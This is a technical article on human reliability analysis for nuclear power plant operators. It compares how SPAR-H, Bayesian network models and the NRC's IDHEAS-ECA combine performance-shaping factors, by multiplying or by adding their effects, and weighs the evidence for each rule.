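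The hierarchy has not become the common standard that Groth and Mosleh wanted. Baweja and colleagues found no standard set among the methods they reviewed, though most of those methods are older than the hierarchy. The NRC's newer IDHEAS method has its own list of 20 factors. The work did improve the data, as HERA's developers dropped more than 50 vague or overlapping details after feedback from Groth's project. Groth designed the hierarchy mainly to supply the variables for Bayesian networks, and researchers have since used it to build networks that also represent how separately defined factors influence one another.

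## A Bayesian network version of SPAR-H

A Bayesian network is a graph in which arrows connect variables and each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of values of its *parents*, the variables whose arrows point to it. In the control-room example, the nominal HEP is 0.01, and SPAR-H multiplies it by 10 when time is barely adequate and by 2 when stress is high. Suppose time is barely adequate in 10% of cases, and stress is high in 70% of those and 10% of the rest. The network has an arrow from time to stress, and arrows from both time and stress to error.

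| Time | Stress | Share of cases | HEP | Share × HEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | High | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.0140 |
| Short | Normal | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.0030 |
| Ample | High | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| Ample | Normal | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.0081 |

The last column adds up to an average HEP of 0.027. Without the arrow from time to stress, the network would treat the two as independent. The average multiplier is 1.9 for time and 1.16 for stress, which is high in 16% of all cases, so the average HEP would be 0.01 × 1.9 × 1.16 = 0.022.

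Now suppose the analyst learns that time is short but not whether the crew is stressed. The HEP is then 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.17, compared with 0.116 without the arrow. If the analyst also learns that stress is high, the HEP is 0.20 with or without the arrow, because the analyst no longer has to infer stress from time.

Ignoring co-variation can therefore lower an average estimate, while double counting raises the estimate for a known situation. Adding the arrow between the factors corrects the average, but it does not fix multipliers in the error table that are too high because someone estimated them one factor at a time.

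### Nine variables and the old formula

Groth and Swiler (2013), in *Use of Limited Data to Construct Bayesian Networks for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, turned SPAR-H into a Bayesian network for action tasks. Several research groups had already built such networks for HRA, but neither the NRC nor any American commercial plant used one. Groth and Swiler hoped that practitioners would more readily accept a network based on a method they knew.

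The network has a variable for each of the eight PSFs and one for error. Every PSF has an arrow to error, but no arrow joins one PSF to another. This keeps the network small. The levels of the eight factors form 19,440 combinations, so a model that let the factors co-vary in any way would need 19,439 probabilities to describe how often each combination occurs, while a model with independent factors needs only 20.

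Those 20 come mostly from an earlier NRC study, which relied on expert opinion and limited knowledge of how the levels are distributed. Many of the figures are areas under a normal curve. Available time, for example, is nominal with probability 0.683, the area within one standard deviation of the mean. Groth and Swiler themselves assigned a probability of one in a million to inadequate time and to an unfit operator, the two levels at which failure is certain.

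Groth and Swiler kept SPAR-H's multiplication to calculate the HEP for each of the 19,440 combinations in the table for error. Their software applies the worksheet's ordinary and corrected formulas, then reduces any result still above 1 to 1. An analyst who knows the level of every factor therefore gets the same HEP as on the worksheet. For example, an action with barely adequate time, extreme stress and high complexity still has an HEP of 0.20, including any double counting.

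The network gives a different result from the worksheet when information is missing. On the worksheet, "insufficient information" has a multiplier of 1, so an unknown condition counts as nominal. The network instead averages over the possible levels. Groth and Swiler illustrate this with ergonomics, keeping the other seven factors nominal.

| What the analyst knows about ergonomics | HEP |
|---|---|
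| Nominal | 0.0010 |
| Poor | 0.0100 |
| Nothing | 0.0033 |
| Either nominal or poor, with no view on which | 0.0025 |
| Nominal or poor, with equal probability | 0.0055 |

The third figure comes from the average multiplier:

$$0.159 \times 0.5 + 0.683 \times 1 + 0.136 \times 10 + 0.023 \times 50 \approx 3.3$$

More than a third of this is due to the last term, for missing or misleading instruments, which the experts thought would occur only 2.3% of the time. A small change in that guess would noticeably change the HEP.

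If the analyst knows nothing about any of the factors, the HEP is 0.078, or 78 times the nominal value. Groth and Swiler suggest that the experts may have been too pessimistic. The experts did give procedures a 55% chance of being worse than nominal, which alone produces an average multiplier of about 8.5. Groth and Swiler also suggest that SPAR-H's nominal HEP may already reflect the usual mix of good and bad conditions. Averaging over the conditions again would then be a different kind of double counting, between the nominal HEP and the multipliers. The 0.078 figure also depends heavily on the correction. Without the correction and the cap, the same probabilities and multipliers would give an average of 0.38.

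The network can also calculate in the other direction, from an error to its likely causes. Given that an error has occurred, the probability that time was barely adequate rises from 0.16 to 0.45, and the probability that procedures were worse than nominal rises from 0.55 to 0.86. These figures follow from SPAR-H's multipliers and the experts' guesses, so they are not independent evidence about what causes errors.

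Groth and Swiler also show how data could replace a guess by the experts, who had given high, nominal and low experience a probability of one third each. Using the ages of workers in the American electric power industry as a stand-in for experience, Groth and Swiler changed these to 55%, 40% and 5%, which lowered the baseline HEP from 0.078 to 0.057. Age is a crude substitute, since they classed everyone under 25 as having low experience, whereas SPAR-H reserves that level for operators with less than six months on the job. Better personnel records would improve the estimate of how often inexperience occurs, but they wouldn't show whether its multiplier should be 3.

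### An arrow from time to stress

Groth and Swiler then draw an arrow from available time to stress, one of the influences in the SPAR-H manual. The three probabilities for stress become a table with a row for each of the five levels of available time, but they do not supply numbers for it. They leave the table for error unchanged and say that keeping the SPAR-H formula would give "conservative results" unless someone adjusted the multipliers.

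This is true only if the multipliers already include some of the overlap, which the SPAR-H manual does not specify. Groth and Swiler state that the developers considered dependency when they set the multipliers, but they do not state how much of it the multipliers include. Either way, the arrow makes no difference once an analyst has rated both time and stress, as SPAR-H analysts always do.

Double counting can be corrected by changing the table for error, since each cell in a Bayesian network's table can hold any probability. Suppose the multiplier of 10 in the invented example was the total effect of short time, so that hurried crews fail 10% of the time overall. If stress still doubles the HEP and is high for 70% of these crews, the two cells for short time should be 0.059 without stress and 0.118 with it, instead of 0.10 and 0.20. The calculation is easy but requires knowing what the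 multiplier measures.

CREAM handles the relationships with fixed rules, which Abrishami, Khakzad and Hosseini (2020) set out in full in *A data-based comparison of BN-HRA models in assessing human error probability*. Besides the rule for working conditions, there are rules for available time (at least four of five other factors must agree), the number of simultaneous goals (two of three) and crew collaboration (two of two). Each changes only a neutral rating. If organisation and training are both poor, for example, a neutral rating for crew collaboration becomes negative. In a Bayesian network, poor organisation and training could make poor collaboration more likely, but an analyst who had watched the crew collaborate adequately could enter that observation, which would settle the rating. CREAM would still change the rating to negative. Its rules are also circular, since available time and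 working conditions affect each other. A Bayesian network cannot contain a loop, so the network version of CREAM has separate variables for the original and adjusted effects.

De Ambroggi and Trucco (2011), in *Modelling and assessment of dependent performance shaping factors through Analytic Network Process*, distinguish dependency between the states of factors from dependency between their influences. High stress may make low attention more likely, which is co-variation with a causal explanation. Poor teamwork may increase the effect of personal factors on the HEP without changing those factors, which is interaction. The analytic network process, a general method for ranking factors that affect one another, addresses the second kind. It gives each factor a weight that combines its direct influence with its indirect influence through other factors, and De Ambroggi and Trucco use these weights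 in SLIM's weighted sum. In an air traffic control case, the weights changed significantly when they included dependency. This change shows that the choice of method matters, but not that the new weights are more accurate. Once the weights are set, SLIM's formula still allows no interaction on the logarithmic scale.

### Routing factors through their psychological effects

Zwirglmaier, Straub and Groth (2017), in *Capturing cognitive causal paths in human reliability analysis with Bayesian network models*, start from the psychological reasons for an error. Their example is a crew that misperceives critical data on a control panel, one of 14 ways of failing in an early version of the NRC's IDHEAS method. For this failure, IDHEAS considers the displays and environment, workload and training, each rated good or bad. Leaving aside the chance of recovery, there are only eight combinations, so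 experts could estimate an HEP for each one directly, without a formula. Their provisional estimates for good displays are:

| | Good training | Poor training |
|---|---|---|
| Low workload | 0.000013 | 0.00013 |
| High workload | 0.00016 | 0.0057 |

Poor training multiplies the HEP by 10 when workload is low and by about 36 when workload is high. Multiplying the separate effects of workload and training would give 0.0016 for the bottom right cell, less than a third of the experts' figure.

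Zwirglmaier and colleagues used research in cognitive psychology to identify three paths to the error. Poor displays or too many alarms can degrade the information before anyone interprets it. High workload and wrong priorities can draw attention away from the data. Experience and training can lead operators to see what they expect to see. One factor can act along several paths, as training does by affecting both attention and expectations.

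Modelling the paths can prevent double counting when two factors act through the same cause. In a hypothetical example, a crew makes an error 10% of the time when its attention fails and 0.1% of the time otherwise. High workload and wrong priorities each cause attention to fail in half of cases, independently of each other. Either condition alone gives an HEP of about 0.05, roughly 50 times the nominal 0.001. Both together cause attention to fail in 75% of cases, which gives an HEP of 0.075, whereas multiplying 0.001 by 50 twice would give 2.5. Each multiplier is correct on its own, but multiplying them overstates the combined effect because wrong priorities add no further risk when workload has already caused attention to fail.

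Analysts cannot observe attention directly, and experts would struggle to estimate its probabilities. Zwirglmaier and colleagues therefore remove it with an algorithm that keeps the relationships among the remaining variables. The algorithm reverses the arrow from attention to error, makes attention's parents into parents of error, and deletes attention. Leaving out the other parents of error, the new table for error is

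$$P(E \mid W, R) = \sum_A P(E \mid A)\,P(A \mid W, R)$$

where $E$ is error, $W$ workload, $R$ prioritisation and $A$ attention. This is the sum behind the 0.075 in the invented case.

Zwirglmaier and colleagues lacked the probabilities needed to calculate this sum for their own network. They based its HEPs on the IDHEAS estimates and assumed, for illustration, that high workload has no effect on a crew that can set priorities. The psychological research therefore determined only the network's arrows.

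Prioritisation also has two roles in the new network. As in IDHEAS, it is one of two questions that define training, and a positive answer to either earns a "good" rating. In the network it also affects the error directly. Consider a crew with good displays and high workload that has not been trained for the scenario. With the experts' original estimates, being able to prioritise lowers the HEP from 0.0057 to 0.00016 under the IDHEAS rules, a factor of 36. In the network it also cancels the effect of workload and lowers the HEP to 0.000013, a factor of about 440. The larger reduction is justified if prioritisation helps in two separate ways, but otherwise the network counts one good answer twice. Zwirglmaier and colleagues leave the role of prioritisation to future research.

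*Causal Pathways Leading to Human Failure Events in Information-Gathering System Response Activities*, by Levine, Al-Douri and Groth, extends the approach to nine ways crews can fail to gather information. They took the factors from Groth and Mosleh's hierarchy and the arrows from 13 psychological and organisational sources. Their network has five mechanisms: prioritisation, bias, attention, procedural error and team coordination. Attention contributes to eight of the nine failures. High load affects attention both directly and by causing stress, and the network separates these two effects, which a single multiplier for load would combine. Levine and colleagues have not yet added probabilities or tested the structure.

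### A comparison on an evacuation simulator

Abrishami and colleagues compared four kinds of network using 129 observations of people trying to reach the lifeboats on a virtual offshore platform. The observations varied in training, visibility (day or night) and complexity (whether hazards blocked some routes). The possible failures were evacuating too slowly, spending too long backtracking and being injured by a hazard.

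In two of the networks, the rules of SPAR-H and CREAM determine the HEPs. A third learns all its probabilities from the data. The fourth uses SLIM's formula but takes the weights and constants from the data. Abrishami and colleagues scored each network by the square root of the sum of the squared differences between its three HEPs and the observed failure rates, so a lower score is better.

| | Slow evacuation | Backtracking | Injury | Distance |
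|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed failure rate | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.18 | |
| Learned network | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.065 |
| SLIM network | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.157 |
| SPAR-H network | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.430 |
| CREAM network | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.790 |

Abrishami and colleagues conclude that networks using data are more accurate than those using only fixed rules. They also tested the networks by dividing the observations into four parts and predicting each part from the other three. The learned network did noticeably worse in this test than on the data it had learned from, a sign of overfitting. The SLIM network's performance barely changed, and they judge it the best choice when data are scarce.

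However, the scores are weak evidence of how well the networks combine factors, because they compare overall failure rates rather than the rates under particular combinations of conditions. Someone who ignored training, visibility and complexity and reported the three observed rates would get a perfect score of zero. The data also could not provide a full test of the combinations, because apparently no participant faced all three bad conditions. Such a participant would have a SLIM rating of 3, and the lowest ratings in the data are all above 4.

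The SPAR-H network was also at a disadvantage. The simulation had no data on five of its eight factors, so Abrishami and colleagues gave every level of those factors the same probability. Available time has five levels and fitness for duty has three, and each includes one level at which failure is certain. The chance of at least one of these two levels occurring is 1 − (4/5 × 2/3), or 47%. If the network followed this description, 0.47 of its HEP of 0.57 came from two conditions that the experiment never measured.

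Abrishami and colleagues recognise that irrelevant factors cause problems. When they added an irrelevant factor for available time to the SLIM network, its distance rose from 0.157 to 0.373. They also warn that their adapted networks may not reflect the performance of the original methods.

### Filling in the tables

A table of error probabilities can represent any interaction among the factors, but only if researchers can fill it in. At an HEP of 0.001, they would need 1,000 attempts under each combination of conditions to expect a single error, or more than 19 million attempts for the whole SPAR-H network. The network version of CREAM has a table with 8,748 combinations, and some researchers split its factors into three groups to make the calculation manageable. Networks that also link successive actions need more tables.

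Most researchers turn to experts. Mkrtchyan, Podofillini and Dang (2015), in *Bayesian belief networks for human reliability analysis*, reviewed applications of the networks and called for algorithms that would spare experts from judging many relationships. They later evaluated five such algorithms in *Methods for building Conditional Probability Tables of Bayesian Belief Networks*. The basic strategy is to ask experts for part of the model and fill in the rest, as Podofillini, Mkrtchyan and Dang (2015) outlined in a workshop talk, *Bayesian Belief Networks and Human Error Quantification*. Filling in the rest requires an assumption about how the factors combine, as SPAR-H's formula does. The advantage is that researchers can choose the assumption for each table and check it against the cells that experts have judged.

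Experts can also disagree widely about a single probability. Zwirglmaier and colleagues asked two HRA specialists and a former submarine reactor operator how often a crew receiving critical data would have more tasks than usual. Their answers were 15%, 30% and 100%, and the network used the average, 48%. Brooker, a critic of Bayesian networks in aviation, doubted that experts could give accurate conditional probabilities for rare events. Groth and Swiler reply that this is a criticism of expert judgement, not of Bayesian networks, and that existing HRA methods have the same weakness. Their reply is fair, but a network with more arrows requires more of these judgements.

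Data can gradually correct the experts' estimates. Zwirglmaier and colleagues treat an estimate as if it came from earlier trials. For example, an HEP of 0.10 might count as 2 errors in 20 trials. After 4 errors in 25 new trials, the total is 6 errors in 45 trials, and the HEP rises to 0.13. They propose using SACADA, a database of operator performance, but its categories do not match those of IDHEAS. Each case would therefore count in proportion to the probability that it matches the conditions in question.

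To calculate that probability, Zwirglmaier and colleagues apply a multiplier for each item in the record, so overlapping factors are again a problem. In their illustrative figures, an overloaded alarm board and a note of multiple alarms each multiply the probability of a normal environment by 0.7. They leave out some items as redundant but keep both of these, so the same alarms could count twice. They demonstrated the updating only with artificial data.

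Recent work still concentrates on scarce data and expert judgement. Podofillini and Dang (2023), in *Bayesian Networks from Scarce Data and Expert Judgment*, emphasise a traceable process for building networks from small datasets, and *Bayesian modeling of expert elicitation in human reliability analysis* (2025) models the experts' judgements themselves. *InSight-R* (2025) uses recorded operator errors, but its network follows the steps of an experimental procedure, so it helps locate errors without measuring how PSFs combine. Chen and colleagues combine Bayesian causal reasoning with machine learning to estimate how well operators understand the state of the plant. They score a factor as 0 when an event report doesn't mention it, so a network trained on their reports may partly learn what investigators tend to write down.

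Ten years after Groth and Swiler's paper, Baweja and colleagues reported that the newest generation of HRA methods, which uses Bayesian networks to model relationships among PSFs, was still not in mainstream use for nuclear plant risk assessments.

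## IDHEAS-ECA: adding factor effects instead of multiplying them

Because researchers rarely have the data to fill in a Bayesian network, analysts still need a formula. NRC staff have replaced SPAR-H's formula in a newer method. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) adds the effects of most of the harmful conditions instead of multiplying them.

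The analyst first breaks an operator action into the tasks it depends on and asks how each could fail. The crew might fail to detect information, understand it, decide what to do, carry out the decision or coordinate with another team. Each relevant failure mode has its own HEP:

$$\text{HEP} = P_{\text{base}} \times \left[1 + \sum_j (W_j - 1)\right] \times \frac{1}{R}$$

The first term depends on three *base factors*: whether information is available and reliable, how familiar the situation is, and how complex the task is. The analyst looks up an error probability for each and combines them as separate causes of failure, any one of which is enough:

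$$P_{\text{base}} = 1 - (1 - P_1)(1 - P_2)(1 - P_3)$$

Probabilities of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, for example, give 0.078, slightly less than their sum of 0.08.

The other 17 factors are *modifiers*. A modifier's weight, $W$, is the error rate with the condition divided by the error rate without it, so it is a multiplier in the sense used so far. SPAR-H would multiply weights of 5 and 3 to get 15. IDHEAS-ECA adds each weight's increase above 1, so the combined weight is 1 + 4 + 2 = 7. The last term, $R$, accounts for recovery and is 1 unless the crew has a realistic chance of noticing the error and correcting it in time, in which case a larger $R$ lowers the HEP.

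IDHEAS-ECA handles available time and stress, which overlap in SPAR-H, differently. The analyst separately estimates the probability that a crew working at a normal pace would run out of time, then combines it with the probability of a mistake. Time pressure and stress form a single modifier, so the analyst cannot record the crew's hurry under two factors. A shortage of time can still raise both probabilities, but running out of time and making a mistake in a rush are different ways to fail.

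### Five rules for the same three conditions

The rules give very different results for the SPAR-H example, a diagnosis with a nominal HEP of 0.01 and weights of 10, 5 and 5.

| Rule | HEP | Assumption about the conditions together | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the probability (SPAR-H) | 2.5 | Each multiplies the error probability by a fixed number | None; exceeds 1 if the product of the weights is above 100 |
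| Multiply the odds (SPAR-H, corrected) | 0.72 | Each multiplies the odds of an error by a fixed number | Approaches 1 |
| Combine as separate causes (IDHEAS-ECA base factors) | 0.19 | Each can cause a failure independently of the others | Approaches 1 |
| Add the increases (IDHEAS-ECA modifiers) | 0.18 | Each adds a fixed number of percentage points | None; exceeds 1 if the combined weight is above 100 |
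| Use only the largest weight | 0.10 | The milder conditions add nothing to the worst one | None; exceeds 1 if a single weight is above 100 |

In the fourth row, the nominal error rate is 1%, and the three conditions add nine, four and four percentage points. The third row treats 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 as three separate chances of failure. Its total is slightly higher than the fourth row's because each of those probabilities already includes the nominal 0.01.

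IDHEAS-ECA does not use the last rule, but one of the developers whom Baweja and colleagues interviewed had worked on a similar method. In it, two or three factors had "veto power", meaning that if one of them was present, the others no longer mattered. The same idea appears in equipment models, where a violent enough shock disables every component regardless of its condition.

The largest-weight rule is correct if the shortage of time caused the stress and the complexity, and the shortage's weight of 10 already covers all the consequences. The rule gives too low an HEP if the milder conditions have effects of their own. In the earlier example of a crew whose attention could fail, two conditions, each with a weight of about 50, together raised the HEP from 0.001 to 0.075. The largest-weight rule would give 0.05 and adding would give 0.10, both much closer than the 2.5 from multiplying.

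Adding also reduces the overestimation caused by double counting. Suppose an analyst records one influence under two modifiers, each with a weight of 5. The correct combined weight is 5, but adding gives 9 and multiplying gives 25. However, adding also gives 9 when two separate conditions each multiply the error probability by 5, and the correct weight is 25. In the Halden simulator study, many methods already gave HEPs that were too low for the hardest tasks. Adding lowers the result most when several bad conditions coincide, so it would worsen this underestimation unless the base probabilities or weights were high enough to compensate.

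Besides its formula, IDHEAS-ECA has a rating rule that protects against double counting. The NRC manual tells analysts to rate the base factors first and to leave out any modifier that describes something the base factors already cover. It gives the example of a procedure that makes operators choose between several strategies. An analyst could record this both as a complex task and as a procedure that requires judgement, but under the rule they should record only complexity. The rule is more useful than SPAR-H's general advice to avoid counting an influence twice, because two analysts who follow the rule will drop the same rating. It does not help when two modifiers overlap.

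The recovery term $R$ can cause double counting in the opposite direction. The method's error rates mostly come from people who checked their own work or had a colleague check it. An analyst who raises $R$ because the crew checks its work therefore counts the checking twice and gets an HEP that is too low. The NRC manual warns against this and reserves $R$ for specific opportunities to correct an error.

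### Multiplication between base factors and modifiers

IDHEAS-ECA adds weights only among modifiers, then multiplies the total by the base probability. Whether it adds or multiplies the effects of two conditions therefore depends on where they appear in its list. Two modifiers, each with a weight of 5, have a combined weight of 9. If one were instead a base factor that raised the base probability fivefold, the two would raise the HEP by a factor of 25.

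This affects the comparison of the five rules, because one of its three conditions was complexity, which is a base factor in IDHEAS-ECA. With SPAR-H's numbers, complexity would raise the base probability from 0.01 to 0.05, and the weights of 10 and 5 for time and stress would give

$$0.05 \times (1 + 9 + 4) = 0.70$$

This is almost the same as SPAR-H's corrected result of 0.72. The calculation tests only the rule, since IDHEAS-ECA has its own probabilities and weights and treats time differently. But it shows that calling the method "additive" can be misleading when a base factor is among the bad conditions.

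The evidence for dividing the factors this way is thin. The NRC commissioned Baweja and colleagues, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, to examine the basis for the formula, and they found no comparable division in the older methods. The people they interviewed thought that some factors usually matter more than others, but none proposed a different formula for them. One, who had worked on an earlier IDHEAS method, did not recall the distinction. Baweja and colleagues point out that the approach is new, so its absence from older methods does not count against it, and they call for more data.

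Multiplying by the base probability can also push the HEP above 1. Baweja and colleagues tested how easily this happens by taking the three highest-weighted modifiers for each failure mode and varying the base probability over 3,671 scenarios.

| Failure mode | Scenarios with an HEP above 1 | Highest HEP |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20% | 18.7 |
| Understanding | 86% | 48.0 |
| Decision-making | 80% | 26.1 |
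| Action | 28% | 19.9 |
| Coordination between teams | 2% | 1.8 |

The review's conclusions give the range as about 1% to nearly 50% of scenarios, which does not match these percentages. The mismatch may come from confusing the percentages with the HEPs themselves, which ranged from slightly above 1 to nearly 50.

These cases are deliberately severe, so the percentages do not show how often an ordinary analysis would produce an HEP above 1. Since a base probability cannot be above 1, an HEP of 48 means the three worst modifiers for understanding have a combined weight of at least 48. With those modifiers, any base probability above about 0.02 gives an HEP above 1.

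The reviewers recommend an S-shaped transformation that keeps HEPs in the same order, stays below 1 and leaves the base probability unchanged when no modifier applies. SPAR-H's correction already has these properties. With a base probability of 0.1 and a combined weight of 48, it would reduce an HEP of 4.8 to 0.84. The correction could also hide double counting in IDHEAS-ECA, as it does in SPAR-H.

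### Evidence for adding

The NRC's developers first presented addition as a simplification. In *Use of IDHEAS General Methodology to Incorporate Human Performance Data*, Xing and Chang (2018) wrote that cognitive studies had not established how conditions and error probabilities are mathematically related, and proposed the simplest linear formula for the time being.

Two literature reviews have directly addressed whether factor effects should be added or multiplied: *Insights on human error probability from cognitive experiment literature* (2015), by Xing, Chang and Siu, and *Combined Effect of Multiple Performance Shaping Factors on Human Reliability* (2020), by Liu and Liu. According to Baweja and colleagues, research that explicitly compares the two rules seems to favour adding. They do not report how many experiments support this or how large the combined effects were. Xing and Chang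 describe the 2015 review as a meta-analysis of part of the data they had collected, but the result they quote from it concerns a single factor, doing two tasks at once, which typically produced error rates one to two times higher than doing one.

Baweja and colleagues also looked at individual studies and earlier reviews. Several concerned physical stresses, including a 1985 review of heat and noise by Hancock and Pierce, and others concerned personal qualities. Mount, Barrick and Strauss (1999) found no evidence in two studies of job performance that conscientiousness mattered more or less for people of high ability. Overall, the results were somewhat mixed but mostly additive, and the combined effect of conditions was very rarely worse than the sum of their separate effects.

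Such studies support adding HEPs only if they measured errors, because two qualities can have additive effects on job performance without having additive effects on the probability of an error.

Error rates for individual pairs of conditions allow a more direct test. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra), the NRC staff collected the data behind the method's probabilities and weights. One table covers combined effects, and each entry gives the error rates when two conditions vary separately and together. The staff illustrate the table with an experiment in which pilots in a centrifuge read aircraft dials at different brightnesses.

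The next table includes that experiment and three others. The driver data come from Xing and Chang, and the data on technicians and control-room crews come from other parts of IDHEAS-DATA. The last two columns apply each rule to the results for the separate conditions. The crew figures are points lost from a performance score of 100, because that study did not report error rates.

| People and conditions | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Adding | Multiplying |
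|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers: inexperience, complex traffic | 12% | 21% | 25% | 32% | 34% | 44% |
| Technicians: afternoon work, analogue meter | 4.5% | 5.7% | 11.1% | 13.7% | 12.4% | 14.3% |
| Pilots: dim dials, high acceleration | 7% | 20% | 7% | 45% | 20% | 20% |
| Control-room crews: two reactors, difficult scenario | 17.5 | 24.5 | 33.8 | 54.3 | 40.8 | 47.3 |

The drivers' results support adding most strongly. Xing and Chang conclude that inexperience and complexity hardly interacted, which is right on the probability scale. (They give two of the four groups the same label, but this conclusion fits only the order shown here.) The technicians' error rate lies between the two predictions, closer to the one from multiplying. The pilots and the control-room crews did worse than either rule predicts. Four examples are too few to show which rule is better on average, especially as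 the NRC staff chose them for other purposes, but they do not suggest that addition is the general pattern.

The pilots' results also depend on which conditions count as normal. The table treats the brightest dials as normal. Raising the acceleration from two to four times gravity made no difference on those dials, so both rules predict that it will not matter on dimmer dials either. But on dials a tenth as bright, the higher acceleration raised the error rate from 7% to 15%. Taking that brightness as normal gives acceleration its own weight and changes the predictions for the dimmer dials.

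| Brightness, relative to the brightest dials | Errors at low acceleration | Errors at high acceleration | Adding | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 10% | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| 1/1,000 | 20% | 45% | 28% | 43% |
| 1/10,000 | 50% | 63% | 58% | 107% |

Multiplying is now about as good as adding in the first row, much better in the middle row and impossible in the last. A researcher could use the same experiment to support either rule by choosing the baseline and the level of brightness. The table of combined effects is therefore most useful if it records all the error rates, as this entry does, and not just whether two factors interact.

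### From the laboratory to the control room

Heat and noise suit experiments because researchers can set each one independently, but the control-room conditions that most concern analysts may combine differently.

One reason is that the laboratory effects are small. Inexperience and complex traffic had weights of about 1.8 and 2.1 for the drivers, which combine to 2.8 by adding and 3.6 by multiplying. SPAR-H's weights of 10 and 5 combine to 14 or 50. Experiments therefore mostly test the rules where their results are close, and analysts then apply the better-performing rule where the results differ widely. Small effects also make the rules hard to test. For the technicians, the two predictions were 12.4% and 14.3%, and a researcher would need more than 2,000 readings under both bad conditions to distinguish them reliably.

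Laboratory error rates are also high. If people already make errors 20% of the time, two conditions cannot each multiply the rate by 10, so their combined effect must be less than multiplicative. The same conditions might still each multiply the HEP of a task that operators fail once in a thousand attempts.

Finally, stress, time pressure and complexity may all take up the same attention, which is less obviously true of heat and noise. An interviewee who was a developer of Nuclear Action Reliability Assessment (NARA) said that stress and time pressure both reduce an operator's mental resources, and thought that good teamwork could compensate for both. Most laboratory participants have no crew to help them, so an experiment on individuals would miss this effect of teamwork.

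Xing and Chang are more optimistic. They found that results from controlled experiments were consistent with those from complex simulations, and they suggest using laboratory error rates as a reference for real tasks. This partly supports applying the laboratory effect of a single condition to real tasks, but it does not show that pairs of conditions combine in real tasks as they do in the laboratory.

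The staffing study in IDHEAS-DATA is closer to the real setting. In a simulator at Halden, nine crews of three licensed operators each worked through eight scenarios, controlling either one reactor process or two with the help of automation. Adding the second reactor lowered the performance score by 7 points in easy scenarios and by 20.5 in difficult ones. Xing and colleagues report that controlling two reactors was workable in easy scenarios but unacceptable in difficult ones. An analyst who added the separate effects of staffing and difficulty would underestimate the problem in difficult scenarios, which are the ones a risk analysis is about. However, the result is harder to interpret because crews controlling two reactors had different tools as well as more work.

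Even a reliable rule for pairs of factors would not cover cases where three or more occur together, as they often do in an accident. The NARA developer suggested experiments on groups of three factors, and Baweja and colleagues adopted this as a recommendation.

### What the developers thought

Baweja and colleagues interviewed eight developers and researchers. Two discussed SPAR-H, one discussed HRA methods in general, and the others discussed CREAM, HEART, NARA, SLIM and a method based on decision trees. Most cited convention as the main reason for multiplying factor effects and had no strong opinion on whether adding them would be better.

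The few who mentioned data disagreed. The one defender of independence, who discussed HEART, had seen no consistent evidence that factors together have a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects. He or she had seen some evidence of a smaller effect, such as noise cancelling the effects of lost sleep. The NARA developer had seen cases where the combined effect of several factors was greater than the sum.

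The SLIM interviewee defended simple linear models because experiments had not shown that more complicated ones predict better. SLIM's linear model in effect multiplies the HEP, however, so this defense is not an argument for adding effects as IDHEAS-ECA does. The interviewee who discussed HRA in general saw no theoretical reason to prefer adding or multiplying, but saw a practical reason to multiply, because it can cover a wide range of probabilities. Three conditions with weights of 10 each give a combined weight of 1,000 by multiplying but only 28 by adding.

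The decision-tree interviewee, who had worked on the IDHEAS method in which experts judge whole combinations of conditions, doubted that either rule was right. Several interviewees thought the exact formula mattered little. They saw an HEP above 1 as a sign that the situation was dangerous and needed improvement. This is reasonable when engineers are looking for weaknesses in a plant, but less satisfactory when they enter the HEP into a risk model, which uses the number itself.

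### Independence does not decide the rule

Baweja and colleagues favour adding the effects of independent factors and possibly multiplying those of interdependent ones, but road engineers follow nearly the opposite rule. They commonly estimate the combined effect of several safety improvements by multiplying their crash factors. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Multiplicative Method* guidance allows this only when engineers presume that the factors are independent and do not overlap.

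The two rules conflict because "independent" can refer to how often conditions occur together (co-variation) or to their combined effect. If it refers to co-variation, an analyst cannot use independence to decide which rule is right. In the control-room example, a hurried and stressed crew fails 6% of the time if the effects multiply and 4% if they add, however often the two conditions coincide.

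Co-variation does, however, distort multipliers that researchers estimate one factor at a time. The table uses the same 10,000 attempts as before.

| True combined effect | One-at-a-time multipliers | HEP by adding | HEP by multiplying | True HEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects multiply | 4.5 and 3.7 | 0.072 | 0.167 | 0.060 |
| Effects add | 3.2 and 2.6 | 0.047 | 0.081 | 0.040 |

Multiplying is further from the truth than adding in both rows. So when harmful conditions tend to occur together and nobody has separated their effects, the analyst has more reason to avoid multiplying, the opposite of the review's conclusion. Adding is not a proper correction, though. It comes close in the first row only because the multipliers are too high and the adding rule gives too low a result, so the two errors roughly cancel. With the true multipliers of 3 and 2, adding would give 0.04 instead of 0.06.

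Now suppose that "independent" means that the effect of one factor, measured in percentage points, does not change with the level of another. The effects of independent factors then add by definition. The effects of interdependent factors need not multiply, because multiplication is only one of many ways in which factors can interact. Noise and lost sleep together may do less harm than the sum of their separate effects, while dim dials and high acceleration together did more than twice the harm predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

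### Changes to the formula

Xing and Chang's 2018 formula multiplied the nominal HEP by the sum of the weights and by an interaction term, which would be 1 if the conditions did not interact. For the pilots with the dim dials, a value of 2.25 would raise the prediction from 20% to the observed 45%. Xing and Chang did not explain how an analyst should choose the value, and an analyst could not tell from a single value for the whole set of conditions which of them interacted.

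The NRC lists the edition that Xing and colleagues published in October 2022, whose formula has only the recovery term in that position. It includes neither an interaction term nor the S-shaped transformation, which the laboratory's reviewers proposed a year later. An analyst who knows that two modifiers are much worse together can express this only by rating one of them as more severe than it is, much as a SPAR-H analyst has to rate a stressed crew as calm to avoid counting its stress twice.

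## Counting the same context twice in a sequence of operator actions

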